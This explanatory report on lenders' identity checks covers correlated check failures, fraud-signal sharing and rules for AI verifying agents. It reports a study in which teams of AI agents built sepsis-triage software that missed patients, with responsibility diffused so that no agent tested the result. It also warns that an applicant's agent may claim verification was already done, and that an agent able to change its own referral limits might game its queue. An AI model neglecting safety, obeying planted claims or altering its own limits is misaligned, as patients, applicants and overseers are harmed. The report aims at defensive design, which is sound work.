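Suppose that five lenders use checks whose errors are independent, and that each check accepts 5% of false identities. The probability that all five accept the same one is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use one shared check that gives them the same answer, the probability is 5%. With 1,000 false identities, each of which applies to every lender, the results are:

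| | Independent checks | One shared check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identities accepted by at least one lender | 226 | 50 |
| Identities accepted by all five | 0.0003 | 50 |
| False accounts opened in total | 250 | 250 |

Sharing a check isn't obviously worse than using independent ones, since the lenders open the same number of false accounts on average and fewer false identities get past at least one lender. The main disadvantage is that lenders can't discover a false identity by comparing results, because a shared check gives them all the same result. With independent checks, at least one of the other four lenders will almost certainly refuse an identity that the first has accepted.

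With a shared check, the lenders also fail at the same time. If a new generator raises the check's false acceptance rate from 5% to 50%, all five lenders become more exposed to fraud on the same day. Honest applicants are also affected. If the check wrongly refuses 5% of them, one in 20 can't borrow from any of the five lenders, whereas with independent checks almost everyone could eventually find a lender.

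This matters even if lenders share only part of a check. Suppose 1% of false identities exploit a weakness in a component that all five products contain, and the remaining errors are independent. The probability that all five lenders accept the same false identity is then about 1%, or 32,000 times as high as with fully independent checks, even though each lender still measures a false acceptance rate of 5%.

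Such common components are likely. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used models from OpenAI, and that the top three cloud providers served more than 80%. These figures don't show that the firms' identity checks fail together, since two firms can use the same model for different tasks. To find out, lenders could run the same false applications through their checks and count how many pass all of them.

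### Sharing fraud signals

Lenders with different checks can help one another by sharing what they discover, as Barr recommended. But the lender that reports a false identity bears the cost, and its competitors get the benefit.

Suppose five lenders each discover 100 false identities a year. Reporting one to the others costs $20 in staff time and saves each of the other four an average of $50. If everyone reports, each lender spends $2,000 and saves $20,000, for a net gain of $18,000. But a lender that reads the others' reports and sends none gains the full $20,000. If all five reason this way, nobody reports and the savings disappear. The obvious remedy is to give access only to lenders that contribute, though some may then send careless reports to keep it.

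Sharing every failed check with other lenders would hurt honest people. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, 594 of the 1,456 applicants who failed the document check were genuine, and they might then be refused everywhere. It would be much safer to share only confirmed cases, with the evidence that confirmed them, an expiry date and a way for the person to correct the record. But the fraudster may reach the next lender before the case is confirmed.

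Even an accurate report reduces Ruth's privacy, because other firms learn from it that someone using her details applied for a loan. The system could also harm competition, because lenders could use it to learn about one another's customers and large members could keep a new lender out. A rule that limits the data to fraud prevention helps only if someone independent checks how members use the data.

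*KYA* (2026), a proposal for software that scores how far a firm can trust its agents, gives an invented example of a milder form of sharing. After an incident that affects many banks, a bank is advised to score its sanctions-checking tool more strictly. A warning about a tool need not name any customer, so it avoids most of the privacy risk, but it wouldn't alert the next lender that Laura Finch is about to apply.

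If five lenders refuse everyone on a shared list, one wrong entry leads all five to refuse the same applicant, just as one wrong answer from software they all use would. Each lender should therefore treat an entry as a reason to ask for more evidence, not as grounds for refusal.

### Who notices the problem in a team of agents

The same loss of a second opinion can occur inside one lender. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

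The team had one manager and eight programmers, who each wrote a separate part. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more of the test set's 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 to 36 points for the next two models and about 1 and 5 points for the others. A small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

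Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Across all models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, which explained 84% of it.

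That figure is less certain than it looks, because the model that judged the behaviours from transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the five being tested and knew how each run had ended. It did have to quote evidence for its judgements. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one of the five models.

The remedies are more useful to a lender than the percentages. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable arrangement gave every agent a written safety specification and made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the authority to change any part of it.

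*KYA* uses an invented bank with separate agents for documents, sanctions, credit risk and overall coordination. A team like this could fail in a similar way. Suppose the base rate is 1% and three agents each find one slightly odd thing about an applicant, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each agent, using only its own evidence, correctly calculates a 2.9% chance of fabrication and passes the file on because that is below the 3.8% threshold. If the three signs are independent, the chance given all of them is 21%, but no agent has the job of combining the evidence.

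Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents that wrote software rather than judged applications. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, and they were set targets they could not meet, whereas a lender can set a threshold that its agents can follow. The study's numbers therefore don't apply to a chain of verifying agents, but a lender can use its design to test one, by giving the same known false applications to a single agent and to the full chain and seeing whether the chain misses more.

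### Rules for a verifying agent

The lender should instruct its agent to treat everything an applicant submits, including messages from Ruth's agent, as evidence and never as instructions. If Ruth's agent writes that the lender has already verified her, the lender's agent should look for the record of that check. Because a model may not follow its instructions, the lender should also limit what its agent can do. An agent that reads documents, for example, doesn't need to be able to pay out a loan. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, the agents at first had access to more tools than any single case required.

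The agent should also report how sure it is and what it could not check. "The Social Security record does not match" and "the Social Security service did not respond" call for different actions, but a single risk score hides the difference. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes a prototype KYC investigator instructed to cite its data, avoid speculation and point out missing information. Such instructions are worth giving, but the lender still has to check the agent's estimates against outcomes. If the agent rates a group of identities as 10% likely to be fabricated, about 10% of them should turn out to be fabricated.

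An agent should refer uncertain cases to a person, within limits that the lender has set. In the earlier example, a $20 review was worth the money when the chance of fabrication was between 0.4% and 90%. An agent that could change those limits might accept doubtful applicants to clear its queue, or refer everyone to avoid mistakes. The lender also has to staff the reviews. If agents referred one in five applicants, as in Guda and colleagues' system, then 100,000 applicants a year would produce 20,000 reviews. At 15 minutes each, these would take 5,000 hours, which would require more than three reviewers at the 1,500 hours per reviewer assumed earlier.

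Somebody has to be responsible for the final decision, and the file should name them. Guda and colleagues attach one case number to every step so that an auditor can reconstruct which evidence and which version of the policy led to a refusal. They acknowledge that a decision can be wrong even when an auditor can fully reconstruct it. Even with a complete record, there must therefore still be a person with the authority to overturn the decision or stop the system.

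Firms and regulators don't yet agree on who should be responsible for AI. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed the main responsibility on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of firms did. A lender would be unwise to assume that the responsibility lies elsewhere, because the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told Reuters that it would use existing rules to hold senior managers responsible. In the United States, the bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing models excludes agents, according to Guda and colleagues, but a lender that uses an agent must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit.

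An agent should not accuse anyone based on a score. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) describe an agent that searches the web for damaging reports about a person and calculates a score. They tested it on people from sanctions and watchlists and on names from academic sources. Those groups are probably easier to tell apart than an applicant named Ruth Keller and a convicted fraudster with the same name. A high score is a good reason for a reviewer to check whether the reports concern the right person. If the lender still refuses Ruth, its letter should not call her a fraud.
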